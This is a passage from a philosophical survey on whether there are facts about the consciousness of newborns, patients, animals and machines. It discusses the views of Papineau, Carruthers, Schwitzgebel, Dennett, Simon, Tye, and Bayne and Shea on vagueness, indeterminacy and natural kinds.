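| Stone | No | No | No | Definitely not |

An adult with brain damage who could still attend to things but could no longer think about their own states would get the same result as the newborn. A patient in a deep coma might have none of the three properties, and then it would be a fact that the patient was not conscious.

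To say that newborns are definitely conscious, Papineau would have to hold that no permissible way of sharpening the word leaves them out, which eliminates the third candidate. The cat would then be definitely conscious too, because it has both of the remaining properties. The octopus and the duplicate would stay unsettled. If he also insisted that the adult with the implant was definitely conscious, that would eliminate the first candidate, and everything in the table except the stone would be definitely conscious.

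So the objection from human cases applies to Papineau by degrees. Each unusual human he insists is conscious may rule out a candidate, and at least two candidates must remain for anything to be unsettled. He could consistently hold that babies and cats are definitely conscious while there is no fact about octopuses and machines. But he would need a reason for treating newborns as clear cases, other than that most people would hate to give them up.

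People could decide to count newborns as conscious. Chin reports that in 1993 Papineau suggested that moral concern for a creature would give us a motive to refine the word "conscious" to include it. Such a decision would be a stipulation, not a discovery, as Carruthers says of any agreed boundary.

### Antony's criticism and the question of reference

Michael Antony argues in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument does not establish its conclusion. One of his objections, which Chin reports, is that Papineau relies on theories on which a concept refers to whatever it tracks, and such theories are notorious for giving concepts too many referents. The surplus of candidates may therefore come from a fault in the theories rather than from anything special about consciousness.

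Chin adds that normal humans of above-average height also have thigh bones of above-average length, yet it is not unsettled which of the two "tall" refers to. Papineau could reply that we also call trees and giraffes tall, which helps settle what the word means. But we also call babies and cats conscious. Papineau sets those uses aside because he thinks the concept is for distinguishing conscious humans from those who are not, and Chin finds no argument for this restriction. The gap is serious because including the wider uses might rule out the very candidates that leave it unsettled whether babies and cats are conscious.

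Antony (2006) makes a different argument in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*. He argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of the view that conscious states are identical with physical states are false. Papineau can accept this without giving up his materialism, because he denies that the concept is sharp. But a reader who is more confident that the concept is sharp than that materialism is true will take the argument as a reason to give up materialism.

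Birch considers another way to settle what "conscious" refers to, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. People use the concept of consciousness to make successful predictions. For instance, someone who consciously sees a face is much more likely to remember it later than someone who registers it unconsciously. Shea proposes that the concept refers to whatever property explains why such predictions succeed.

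Birch doubts that Shea's proposal can help us choose between a function and the neurons that carry it out. Anything the function explains about human memory, the neurons also explain, at a lower level. We could tell the two apart with predictions about creatures that have the function but different neurons, but counting those predictions as successes would mean assuming that the creatures are conscious. Birch thinks the proposal may do better against Carruthers, who is concerned with how closely a creature's workspace must resemble a human one.

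It may also do better with attention and higher-order thought, although Birch does not discuss that pair. Neither is just the mechanism that implements the other, so one of them could explain the link with memory better than the other. If attention explained the link and higher-order thought added nothing, we would have a principled reason to drop higher-order thought, the candidate that leaves the case of newborns unsettled.

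Chin similarly objects that Papineau writes as if scientists could separate two candidates only by finding a creature with one and not the other, when they also choose between hypotheses by asking which gives the best explanation. Papineau became less pessimistic about what further data could show in 2007, after reading Block's detailed use of experimental results.

### A repair by precisifications

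The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accused Papineau of contradicting himself. Papineau says that pain is identical with a material property, which seems to imply that "pain" refers to a particular property. Yet he also says of every candidate that it is not definitely the one.

In *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, Christopher Mole removes the contradiction by considering all the permissible ways of making the word "pain" precise, called precisifications. On each one, "pain" refers to a material property, but not always the same one. So "pain is some material property" is definitely true, while "pain is this pattern" and "pain is this chemical event" are both unsettled.

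Mole gives the example of a multinational that buys Jones's Brewery and moves production to another site. There may be no fact about whether the new product is Jones's Beer. If there isn't, then even before the sale it was unsettled which property the name stood for. But a drinker who said "This is Jones's Beer" before the sale was telling the truth. In the same way, a healthy adult who says "I am in pain" can be telling the truth even though nothing has settled exactly which property pain is.

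The repair succeeds against Bermúdez. Oddly, it lets a statement of the form "there is a property that..." be true without being true of any particular property. But anyone who treats heaps of sand this way already accepts that some grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, although no particular grain does. Mole also suggests a more cautious version, in which Papineau says only that pain is identical with a material property on every permissible sharpening.

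Mole's repair does not answer Antony's objection. Mole assumes that the candidates are all permissible readings of the word, and Antony denies that Papineau's argument establishes this.

### Whether the duplicate "definitely feels as it does"

Many people will object that the duplicate either feels a certain way or does not. Papineau agrees that it "definitely feels as it does, however that is". In his view, the only unsettled question is whether human words apply to how it feels.

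This is a reasonable view of pain. Mole mentions the experience of someone who has been tickled too much, which may be neither definitely pain nor definitely not pain. The feeling itself is definite, and only whether to call it pain is in doubt.

But Papineau wants to say the same about being conscious at all, and there the reply fails. To feel some way is to be conscious, so if the duplicate definitely feels some way, it is definitely conscious, which he denies. If it is unsettled whether the duplicate feels anything, "it feels as it does" can mean only that the duplicate is as it is, which is also true of a stone.

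Papineau changes his wording here. He asks whether the duplicate's "mode of being" is enough like ours to count as conscious, and he says that cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones have modes of being too. He is most consistent if read as saying that everything about the duplicate's physical make-up and workings is definite, and that there is nothing else for its experience to be. A materialist can accept that, but it doesn't tell us whether the duplicate feels the pin. Telling a parent that a newborn definitely has its own mode of being would leave the same question about the newborn unanswered.

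Papineau also says that all of these beings resemble conscious humans in some respects and differ in others, so nothing determines whether they count as conscious. Taken literally, this would mean that there is no fact about whether stones are conscious. The argument from too many candidates more sensibly implies that stones are not conscious, because they have none of the candidate properties.

Papineau's later work, *The Problem of Consciousness*, extends the uncertainty to ordinary adults. He doubts that there is a good question about whether early visual processing in a healthy human brain is conscious, and he groups this case with fish and insects. He accepts a real difference between states that a person can use in reasoning and controlling action and states that they cannot, but he doubts that nature contains a further division between states that are like something and states that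 are not. He compares introspection to television news, where events appear because cameras happened to be there, not because the events glowed. A pain that a healthy adult reports is still a clear case of consciousness, but other states in the same person's brain are not.

But he ends that discussion with a remark that is hard to reconcile with his earlier view. He says that a physical state need only play a role in reasoning and planning action, and so belong to a creature's integrated mental life, for there to be something it is like to have it. If so, the silicon duplicate is conscious after all, and so is any cat, octopus or infant whose states play such a role.

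## The view that human consciousness is indeterminate in places too

Papineau came to doubt that there is always a fact about which states of a healthy adult's brain are conscious. Daniel Dennett argued that there may be no fact about exactly when an adult becomes conscious of something, or whether the adult was briefly conscious of it at all. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases in humans as well as in animals. Dennett and Schwitzgebel both expect that in some human cases there is no fact, so neither would treat the objection from human cases as a refutation.

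### Two accounts of a moving spot

In 1976 the psychologists Kolers and von Grünau flashed a red spot and then, a short distance away, a green one. People reported seeing a single spot that moved towards the second position and turned abruptly from red to green on the way. This is puzzling because the colour seemed to change before the second flash, when the brain had no information yet about a green spot.

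In a 1992 paper, Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne compare two explanations. They call one Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, which were staged but could be remembered accurately. On this account, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, makes up the movement in between, and only then is the person conscious of anything. They call the other Orwellian, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old records. Here the person is conscious of a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but a fraction of a second later the brain replaces that memory with one of a moving spot.

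An experimenter might try to decide between them by asking people to press a button as soon as they experience the red spot. The green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one, so on the Stalinesque account people can't become conscious of the red spot before then. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect people to press sooner than that delay would allow, and equally quickly whether or not a green spot follows. That seems to favour the Orwellian account. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain detected the red spot and started the button press before the person was conscious of it.

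The person cannot settle the matter either, because on both accounts they sincerely remember a moving spot. Even what happens in the brain, and where and when, is the same on both accounts. The accounts differ only in whether the brain added the movement before or after the person became conscious of the spots, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "a difference that makes no difference".

Dennett and Kinsbourne think that insisting one of the accounts must be true, even if nobody can find out which, assumes there is a place in the brain where everything comes together to be experienced. They call it the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland before anyone could be conscious of them. If there were such a place, what arrived there first would settle which account was true. On their multiple drafts model, different parts of the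 brain work out a thing's position, colour and movement at different times and keep revising the results. No version is the official one, and what people report may depend on when someone asks them. Picking one moment in this process as the moment of consciousness is therefore arbitrary, like picking one of twenty drafts that an author had emailed to readers and calling it the publication.

Very little in this experiment is unsettled. The person is definitely conscious throughout and ends up believing that the spot moved. If the gap between the flashes is longer, people report two stationary spots and only afterwards a sense that the first must have moved. According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, there is no answer to whether someone who reports smooth movement was conscious of a stationary red spot for a fraction of a second beforehand.

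Their argument requires that nothing about how the brain works gives a reason to draw the line at one point rather than another. Supporters of the workspace theory think ignition gives such a reason. They can say the person was briefly conscious of the stationary red spot if the workspace broadcast it before the green one arrived, and not otherwise. Dennett could answer that broadcasting takes time and spreads by degrees. But if ignition is as abrupt as the theory predicts, that would leave only a few milliseconds unsettled. People who believe in qualia won't be persuaded by the argument either.

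Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, draws the much larger conclusion that we should stop assuming there is a line between creatures that have experiences and creatures that do not. Even in adults, he says, there is no principled way to tell when the "mythic light bulb" of consciousness is on. He compares debating whether all mammals are conscious to wondering whether any birds are wise. He calls it "the merest presumption" that a newborn experiences the activity in its brain as anything at all. He recommends developing a theory of adult human consciousness first and then seeing which of its features babies and animals share.

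The moving spot does not support this conclusion by itself. There is no exact moment at which night falls, but it is definitely dark at midnight. Similarly, the lack of a fact about a fifth of a second of an adult's life does not show that there is no fact about whether a newborn feels anything all day. To reach that conclusion, Dennett needs his wider view that being conscious of something is just having a collection of abilities to notice it, react to it and report it. A baby can have some of these abilities without the others.

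### Four options on the way from egg to child

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, does not rely on any particular illusion. He considers a series of systems that differ only slightly from one to the next, with apparently non-conscious systems at one end and apparently conscious ones at the other. He says there are only four possibilities:

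1. Everything in the series is conscious.
2. Nothing in it is conscious.
3. Consciousness begins with a sudden jump somewhere along the series.
4. There are in-between cases, which are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

A fertilised egg takes about 150 million seconds to become a four-year-old who can describe a headache, and the child hardly changes from one second to the next.

On the first option, the fertilised egg is conscious. Panpsychists, who think that even electrons have experiences, may accept this. But Schwitzgebel points out that most of them do not think every collection of particles has experiences of its own, so they would still have to say when the embryo as a whole began to have experiences, and whether this happened suddenly. On the second option, the four-year-old is not conscious, and presumably nobody else is either. Schwitzgebel rejects both options,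 as almost everyone would.

The third option implies that there was a particular second before which the child had never had an experience. Schwitzgebel considers two versions. In the first, consciousness arrives as part of a large change, as when water freezes and many of its properties change together. We would then expect the child's memory, attention and behaviour to change together too, but he says there is no evidence of such a moment in a foetus or an infant, and that even birth takes time. In the second, consciousness arrives suddenly while everything else changes gradually. It would then make little difference to what the child does or thinks, and scientists could not use behaviour or brain activity to find out when it arrived.

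Alternatively, consciousness might begin with the smallest possible experience. In an earlier version of the argument, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel borrows an image from the philosopher Charles Siewert, who imagines a person's visual field shrinking to a grey dot and then disappearing. A child's first experience might be like that dot. Schwitzgebel objects that a lizard has complex eyesight, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. The objection applies equally well to a foetus. By the time it is developed enough to be a plausible candidate for consciousness, it can probably sense a good deal, and it would be odd if its only experience were a dot.

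That leaves the fourth option, a period during which the developing child is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. The argument does not establish when this period falls. Schwitzgebel assumes that newborns are conscious and so places it before birth, adding that its timing and length depend on which theory of consciousness is correct. The period might end well before birth if consciousness requires only a simple kind of broadcasting, but it might last into early childhood if consciousness requires thoughts about one's own states. In that case, there would be no fact about whether a newborn feels an injection.

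The weakest step is the rejection of a sudden jump. The lack of evidence for a jump is not strong evidence against one, since nobody knows what to measure in a foetus. Schwitzgebel's better reason is that nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly a creature learns. If one of these theories is right, a perfectly sharp beginning would be surprising. Even ignition takes time, so at some instant it would be only partly complete.

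The argument also depends on what a borderline case is. If Williamson is right that vague words have sharp boundaries, there would be a first second of consciousness. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this in a note and says that people who agree with Williamson should take his own claim to be that "conscious" is vague in the way that "green" is. On their view, there would be a fact about whether each foetus is conscious, but it would be a fact about where the boundary of the word "conscious" lies.

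### Whether the light must be either on or off

Many people cannot conceive of a borderline experience. Papineau describes the difficulty in his review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness Through the Looking Glass*. We feel that the light of consciousness is either on or off, and that even a dim light is definitely on. If we try to imagine a foetus halfway to being conscious, we imagine either a faint experience or nothing at all.

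In *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel agrees that we fail when we try to imagine a borderline case, but he argues that the attempt contradicts itself. To imagine what a state is like, we have to imagine it feeling some definite way, but a borderline state does not definitely feel any way. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones, which would hide any borderline cases that exist. Being unable to picture something also does not show that it is impossible. Nobody can picture 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of −1, yet mathematicians and physicists use such numbers without contradiction.

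This means that many familiar examples are not borderline cases. A reader of the post remembered having eye surgery under a local anaesthetic and hearing the surgeon talk without taking in the words. She suggested that this patchy experience was borderline. Schwitzgebel answered that if she definitely had some experience, however little, then she was definitely conscious. In a borderline moment, it would be unsettled whether she was having any experience at all.

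Schwitzgebel's reply succeeds against the argument that borderline consciousness is impossible because nobody can imagine what it is like, but it does not give us a positive idea of such a state. With baldness, we can count a man's hairs and see why people hesitate over whether to call him bald. We cannot do anything similar for a foetus until we know which physical or functional property consciousness depends on. Schwitzgebel admits this, and says that if he knew the workspace theory was true, he could point to workspaces of intermediate size.

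Another reader raised a harder problem. One man with plenty of hair can be closer to being bald than another, but it is hard to say how one definite experience could be closer than another to not being an experience. Schwitzgebel has since offered two answers. The first is that some words are vague even though their clear examples can't be ranked in this way. Cars and buses are equally clear examples of vehicles, while a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline one. The second, which he prefers not to rely on, is that less vivid or less widely broadcast experiences may be closer to the border.

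He is right to be cautious about the second answer. *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) argues that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective like "wet", for which any amount is enough. A drowsy person could then be less conscious than an alert one and still be definitely conscious, so a ranking of experiences would not by itself provide a borderline case. This may also be why a dim light seems to count as fully on. But the observation about dim lights does not rule out borderline cases, because a towel that has been on the line all afternoon may be neither definitely wet nor definitely dry, even though any wetness counts.

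The strong intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases still conflicts with the general argument about gradual change. If experience is nothing over and above what the brain does, we have good reason to distrust the intuition, because what the brain does changes gradually. Someone who thinks experience is a further property lacks that reason, and may prefer to reject theories that make consciousness depend on something graded. Antony and Simon have also argued that borderline cases are impossible, on grounds that go beyond the image of a light.

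### What becomes of the human cases

Carruthers and Schwitzgebel agree that what the workspace theory describes comes in degrees across species and during childhood. But Schwitzgebel rejects Carruthers's claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing. On his view, consciousness can have borderline cases, as baldness does, so a theory based on something graded is no longer a bad fit for it.

This makes the human cases much less awkward for him. If consciousness has no sharp boundary, we should expect borderline cases among foetuses and patients recovering from brain injuries, and perhaps among infants too if consciousness requires a lot. He also doesn't have to treat all animals and infants alike. A dog or a one-year-old may be far enough from the boundary to be definitely conscious, which Carruthers cannot say. But Schwitzgebel cannot guarantee that a healthy adult's states are all definitely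 conscious or definitely not. People usually see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before another masks it, and usually do not see one shown for 30. At durations in between they are often unsure, and he suggests that some of their experiences of these images may be borderline conscious. He says the same of sensations that people are not attending to, such as the feeling of their shoes. He thinks there are probably some borderline cases in healthy adults, but does not insist on any one example.

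His 2026 post *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* goes further. It suggests that indeterminate consciousness may be common in humans, and that we may not notice because introspection and memory make our experiences seem more definite than they were. If so, our feeling that we are always either conscious or not would be poor evidence that we are. But it is hard to see how anyone could test this suggestion, since people would have to use introspection to report the indefinite states.

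The same post predicts that borderline cases may be more common in machines. An engineer could build a workspace that sends information to a machine's planning system but not to its speech or memory, so that ignition is only partial. But Schwitzgebel, unlike Papineau, hopes that the word "conscious" picks out a single property, even if nobody knows what it is. If it does, there may be a fact about whether a silicon duplicate of a human is conscious, though we cannot discover it. Others have used the idea that consciousness has vague boundaries to question whether silicon could be conscious at all. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) relies partly on this idea to resist Chalmers's argument, which imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon a few at a time. He calls the idea plausible but controversial.

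Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. On this view, it is definitely false that newborns, octopuses or healthy adults are phenomenally conscious. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), who think the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, mention that Dennett's later illusionism might be read as implying that the number is always zero. But illusionists still believe in the ordinary mental states that people mistake for phenomenal ones, and they can ask who has those. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024), who prefers illusionism, thinks there will often be no fact about whether an animal or a machine has them, because its states will resemble ours in some ways and not in others. Whether to count such a creature would be a decision about words. So illusionists face much the same dispute about newborns as people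 who believe in phenomenal consciousness.

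## The view that there are facts about infants, patients and animals alike

Realists in this dispute think that a newborn, an unresponsive patient and an octopus each either has experiences or does not, even if nobody ever finds out which. Carruthers and Papineau reply that nothing settles how far the concept of consciousness extends. To answer them, a realist has to show either that the concept leaves no cases open or that something other than human usage settles the open ones.

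### An argument against borderline cases

Schwitzgebel explains away the feeling that consciousness must be either on or off, but Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have tried to turn it into an argument. According to Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* (2016), Antony (2006, 2008) argues that a vague concept must involve something that varies between clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases, as the amount of hair does with baldness. Antony thinks our concept of consciousness has no material content, so nothing in it can vary like this and the concept is not vague. Simon accepts the conclusion but not the argument. In his view, someone may believe that conscious beings must be functionally complex and still find zombies conceivable, and complexity would then vary much as hair does.

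Simon's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a word has a borderline case, some description of that case can show a fully competent speaker why it is borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable. So nobody can work out from a physical and functional description of a creature, even with perfect knowledge of how to use the word "conscious", that the creature is not definitely a zombie.
3. Anyone who could see that a creature was borderline conscious could work out that it was not definitely a zombie.
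4. So no physical or functional description can show that a creature is borderline conscious.
5. No other description that anyone has proposed can show this either.
6. Therefore "conscious" has no borderline cases.

The first premise fits ordinary words like "tall" well. By average European standards, a man who is five feet ten is borderline tall, and knowing his height is enough to see why. We might likewise describe a fish's brain in full, or a signal that has only just failed to spread through the workspace. But by the second premise, each description leaves open that the creature is definitely a zombie, so it cannot show that the creature is a borderline case of consciousness.

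The fifth premise covers descriptions in terms of experience, such as a listener hearing quieter and quieter sounds until she is unsure whether she heard anything. Simon answers that there could still be a sharp cut-off that she fails to notice.

Simon denies only that a creature can be borderline conscious at a particular moment. He allows that it may be unsettled which kind of experience someone is having, or whether they were conscious for most of a given period.

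People who believe in borderline cases will probably reject the first premise. A mixture of three parts water to one part of a lookalike substance may be a borderline case of water, although nobody could have seen why before chemistry. Simon can allow for this because the rules for using "water" may tie the word to whatever substance fills the lakes and rivers. He thinks no such rule connects "conscious" with anything physical, which is why zombies are conceivable. But he admits the rules may have features we do not yet understand. Russellian monists, for example, think that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that this missing nature explains consciousness. If they are right, concepts we have not yet developed might let us see why a foetus is a borderline case.

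### Sharp but still unsettled

Even if Simon's argument succeeds, it does not establish that there is a fact about whether newborns are conscious, because a word can be unsettled without being vague. Simon illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Everyone has done only a limited number of sums. The sums a person has done fit the rule of addition, but they also fit a strange rule that agrees with addition so far and gives the answer 5 from now on. If nothing else determines which rule the person means by "plus", then what they mean by "67 plus 58" is unsettled. Yet it would be odd to call "plus" vague, since even an excellent speaker could not be expected to notice anything doubtful about that sum.

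Simon leaves open whether "conscious" is unsettled in this more radical way. Papineau's argument that too many properties fit our use of the word suggests that it is. Simon argues that the word is not vague because no rules connect it with anything physical, and he notes that this lack of rules has led Papineau and others to conclude that the word is indeterminate. Simon's argument therefore counts against Schwitzgebel, who expects an in-between period in every child's development. It does not count against Papineau, or against Carruthers, who already agrees that consciousness is all-or-nothing.

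The distinction may even help Carruthers with infants, who seem to conflict with his claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing in humans. In his review of Carruthers's book, Simon suggests a weaker claim: if a being is definitely conscious, each of its states is either definitely conscious or definitely not. Infants would not conflict with it, because they are not definitely conscious. But Simon doubts that introspection can establish even this claim, since it is harder to rule out every kind of indeterminacy than to rule out vagueness.

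Materialists who accept a sharp boundary face serious problems. Antony points out that the leading theories are vague, so they could be only approximately correct. Something would also have to pick out one exact property from a long series of nearly identical ones, and Simon says his argument gives materialists no method for doing this.

Michael Tye tries to avoid the difficulty in his 2021 book on vagueness and the evolution of consciousness. He accepts that consciousness is sharp, meaning that it has no borderline cases. He concludes that, because brains evolved gradually, consciousness did not begin with them, and he attributes a simple form of it to the basic particles of matter. A larger system is conscious when this simple form passes from its parts to representations that are ready to guide action and thought. Rocks have no such representations, so they are not conscious even though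 their particles are. Tye compares this to a play, which may not be elegant as a whole even if every act is.

Papineau objects in his review that representations become ready to guide action by degrees, as Tye admits, so consciousness would still have to pass to the whole at some arbitrary moment in a foetus's development. Papineau would rather give up the assumption that consciousness is sharp. People once thought that nothing could be borderline alive because they believed in a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked, but they now accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye answers that giving up the vital force did not mean denying anything obvious, whereas a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that nobody had ever had an experience. But Papineau proposes only that we stop thinking of experience as something extra and non-physical, not that we deny it exists.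 A deflationist has no reason to follow Tye in attributing experiences to electrons.

### A centre for the mind

A realist can also argue that there is a natural boundary between creatures that are conscious and those that aren't. One way to find it is to look for a natural kind closely connected with the global workspace, and Carruthers identifies two. Simon finds this approach the most plausible of the several Carruthers considers for settling which creatures are conscious.

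One is the job of providing a centre for the mind, so that many systems can coordinate their activities around a single set of representations. A creature whose feeding and escape systems shared no signals would have no such centre. The other is a biological kind consisting of the attention-like networks that do this job in animals. It is narrower, because a silicon machine could have a centre without a network of this biological type. Neither kind has a perfectly exact boundary, but Simon says that on either one, the unclear cases would be among animals only distantly related to humans, and many animals would be definitely conscious.

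Applying the two kinds to humans is an inference, but the results seem fairly clear for older babies. A one-year-old who hears a voice, looks for the face and crawls towards it is coordinating several systems around the same information. The child also has the human attention network, though it is still developing. It would be hard to include monkeys on either proposal and exclude this child. An adult who had lost language would also qualify if the injury had spared the network. A newborn or a late-stage foetus might be nearer the boundary, depending on how much its systems already coordinate.

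Carruthers rejects both kinds for two reasons. The first is that they do not explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. As Black reports, Carruthers thinks people are puzzled because broadcast contents reach the systems for reflection and speech, which allow people to conceive of zombies. An animal can have a centre for its mind without having either system.

But an explanation of why consciousness puzzles us may mention things that are not part of consciousness, just as an explanation of why astronomers disagree about a star may mention their telescopes. Carruthers can reply that without an explanation of the puzzle, the workspace theory shows only that broadcasting accompanies consciousness. That would be a reason to add an account of how people think about experience, but a creature might still have experiences without being able to think about them.

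His other reason, which he also relies on in the negative argument, is that people do not use phenomenal concepts to name whatever science may find behind their experiences.

### Whether usage alone fixes what a concept covers

Simon explains how a concept could pick out a natural kind without anyone intending it to. On a view called reference magnetism, which he attributes to the philosopher Ted Sider, a word or concept tends to refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit its use. Addition is more natural than the strange rule, which would explain why "plus" means addition even though a person's past sums fit both. Anna's "a state like this" might likewise refer to a natural kind she has never heard of. There could then be a fact about whether newborns and octopuses are conscious, even though usage doesn't settle their cases.

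Below his post *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that someone who uses such a concept makes no commitment about underlying structures or functional roles. Simon can agree, because naturalness is supposed to settle what a concept refers to precisely when the thinker's commitments do not. A deflationist would do better to ask why naturalness should affect what a private thought refers to. Most of us are sure that "plus" means addition, so we have a reason to look for something that makes it mean that. People who doubt that there is a fact about whether octopuses are conscious do not have the same reason to look for something that settles what their concept of consciousness refers to.

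The realist also needs one candidate to be the most natural. But scientists who study clearly conscious creatures may find several overlapping natural kinds among them, which Chin calls the multiple kinds problem. Birch (2022) describes such a case, a choice between a neuronal mechanism found only in mammals and the more widely shared function it carries out. Biologists might regard the mechanism as more natural, and psychologists the function. If neither is more natural overall, naturalness doesn't determine whether an octopus is conscious.

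Realists could say that there is an answer we will never know. Chin discusses the philosopher Jesse Prinz's version of this view, but prefers to let different groups of scientists stipulate that "conscious" refers to different kinds, as long as the evidence constrains their choices. Chin argues that biologists can legitimately do this with "species", which they define in several ways for different purposes.

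This could be a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't give realists the facts they want. One laboratory might count a foetus as conscious and another might not, without either being mistaken. Ned Block warns that such stipulations may not last, because people would still ask whether a newly included creature's states felt like anything. Carruthers would say that there was no further fact for them to ask about.

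### Consciousness investigated like hepatitis

The best way to find out whether there is a single natural kind may be to look for one. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, propose investigating consciousness as doctors investigated hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. They then noticed that one form spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to develop and was related to blood transfusions. Researchers eventually found that different viruses caused the two forms. Doctors still use the old symptoms as a rough guide, but a test for the virus can now correct a diagnosis based on them.

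For consciousness, researchers would start with signs that most of them already accept, such as reporting a stimulus, acting deliberately on it and remembering it later. They would add others, including the ability to learn that one thing predicts another, and test whether the signs come and go together. If the signs did, researchers would then look for the reason. Bayne and Shea count a set of properties as a natural kind if the properties occur together more often than chance would predict, and for a single reason. That reason might be a way of processing information, something about how neurons work, or a shared evolutionary history.

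Carruthers wrote in 2018 that we use our concepts of experience to refer to "those felt qualities themselves", not to an underlying natural kind. Bayne and Shea reply that this is a false contrast, because the felt quality may itself be a natural kind. Even if nobody intends to refer to a natural kind, the property they refer to may be one. A person in pain knows how the pain feels, in the sense that they are having it. But they can't learn from having it whether pain is a natural kind, just as a patient can't learn from having hepatitis that there is a virus.

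This is a good answer to the claim that the way we think about experience rules out natural kinds. It is a weaker answer to Carruthers's claim that nothing settles which creatures are conscious. For him to have good reason to abandon it, researchers would have to find a single mechanism behind the signs of consciousness, and something would have to make that mechanism what people think about when they think "this". Some philosophers and scientists doubt that any such kind exists, and Bayne and Shea accept that their approach would fail without one.

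If there is a mechanism behind consciousness, it would settle many human cases. Babies are human, so their brains probably don't produce consciousness by one mechanism and then replace it with another as they grow. Whether a baby feels pain would then depend on whether the baby has the mechanism behind adult pain.

Other species are harder to assess, because a mechanism found in humans may include details that matter only in humans. Bayne and Shea compare this to nitrogen, which people ordinarily encounter as a gas. Chemists understood nitrogen well enough to see that being a gas depends on temperature and pressure and is not essential to it. Similarly, if researchers understood how a type of neuron helped to produce the signs of consciousness in mammals, they might discover that different cells played the same role in an octopus. A machine would be fairly easy to assess if the explanation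 were a way of processing information. If the explanation were something found only in living things, researchers would still have to ask whether anything non-living could be conscious.

Bayne and Shea consider a practical worry from the philosopher Ian Phillips that researchers who start with different signs may find different clusters. They reply that researchers already agree about many of the signs and will keep adding others, so separate groups should end up with the same kind if there is one to find. But they admit that one group might settle on something like hepatitis A and another on something like hepatitis B.

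*Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (2022) argues that the approach faces a further problem. Because there may be conscious experiences that nobody has classified as conscious, the approach cannot distinguish consciousness from cognitive access, which is roughly the availability of information to reasoning and report. If people briefly experience more than they can report, the experiences they cannot report would have few of the usual signs, so researchers might discover the mechanism of access and mistake it for the mechanism of consciousness. The mistake would be especially serious for newborns if they have experiences that their immature minds cannot yet use.

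Bayne and Shea don't start from an existing theory, partly because no theory has wide support. *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* objects that disagreement does not show that any particular theory is wrong. The objection is fair, but someone who starts from the workspace theory still has to decide which consumer systems it requires, and looking for clusters is at least a way of investigating that.

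Their approach does not guarantee a fact in every case, because natural kinds can have borderline members. Bayne and Shea call this consequence mildly counter-intuitive. It also conflicts with Simon's argument. A realist who accepts that argument needs a natural kind with a perfectly sharp boundary, and few biological kinds have one. A realist who allows borderline cases can say that there are facts about most infants and animals, though perhaps not about every foetus or every worm.

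### Birch's dilemma

Simon, Bayne and Shea all dispute Carruthers's account of what fixes reference. Jonathan Birch poses a further dilemma for the account. If intentions fix what "a state like this" refers to, the phrase should refer to a felt property, which conflicts with Carruthers's rejection of qualia. If intentions do not fix it, Carruthers loses his reason for excluding natural kinds.

Barcellos supports the first half with a 2010 study by Sytsma and Machery. He takes it to show that when people talk about consciousness, they mean states that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. This is weak support, because the study concerns a public word and Carruthers is talking about a private way of thinking.

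Carruthers can avoid this problem by saying that the concept's reference depends on how people are disposed to classify their experiences, not on what they intend. Anna may believe her experience has some non-physical quality, but if broadcast contents are what lead her to think "this", the concept can still refer to those contents.

But he would then have to stop appealing to intentions in arguing against natural kinds. Anna's dispositions fit broadcasting to the full set of human systems, but they fit a simpler mechanism within it just as well, because in her the two always occur together. Carruthers can accept this and say that nothing settles which one her concept refers to, as he concludes about animals. Simon can say that it refers to the more natural one. So the dilemma removes one of Carruthers's reasons for excluding natural kinds, but it does not show that concepts of experience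 refer to them.

Birch also accuses Carruthers of a double standard. Most people believe both that consciousness has no degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Carruthers treats the first belief as one that no scientific discovery could overturn, but expects us to give up the second. Birch thinks that if we have to give up either, it is more likely to be the first.

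Carruthers could defend the difference by arguing that people learn from their own faint experiences that even a faint experience is definitely an experience, whereas nobody can check by introspection whether there is a fact about whether an octopus is conscious. But this supports the first belief only for creatures like us, and he needs it to hold for animals too. Otherwise he could not object to saying that an octopus is conscious to some degree. He might rely instead on his counterfactual test, which does not assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing, but that test has its own problems.

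Birch also objects that the part of the workspace that matters may turn out to be a core mechanism that many animals definitely share. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, look for the beginnings of the workspace well outside the human line. *Conscious birds* reports that neuroscientists were highly sceptical about animal consciousness twenty years ago, but that some now take it for granted in great apes and some monkeys, and that there is debate about fish and insects.

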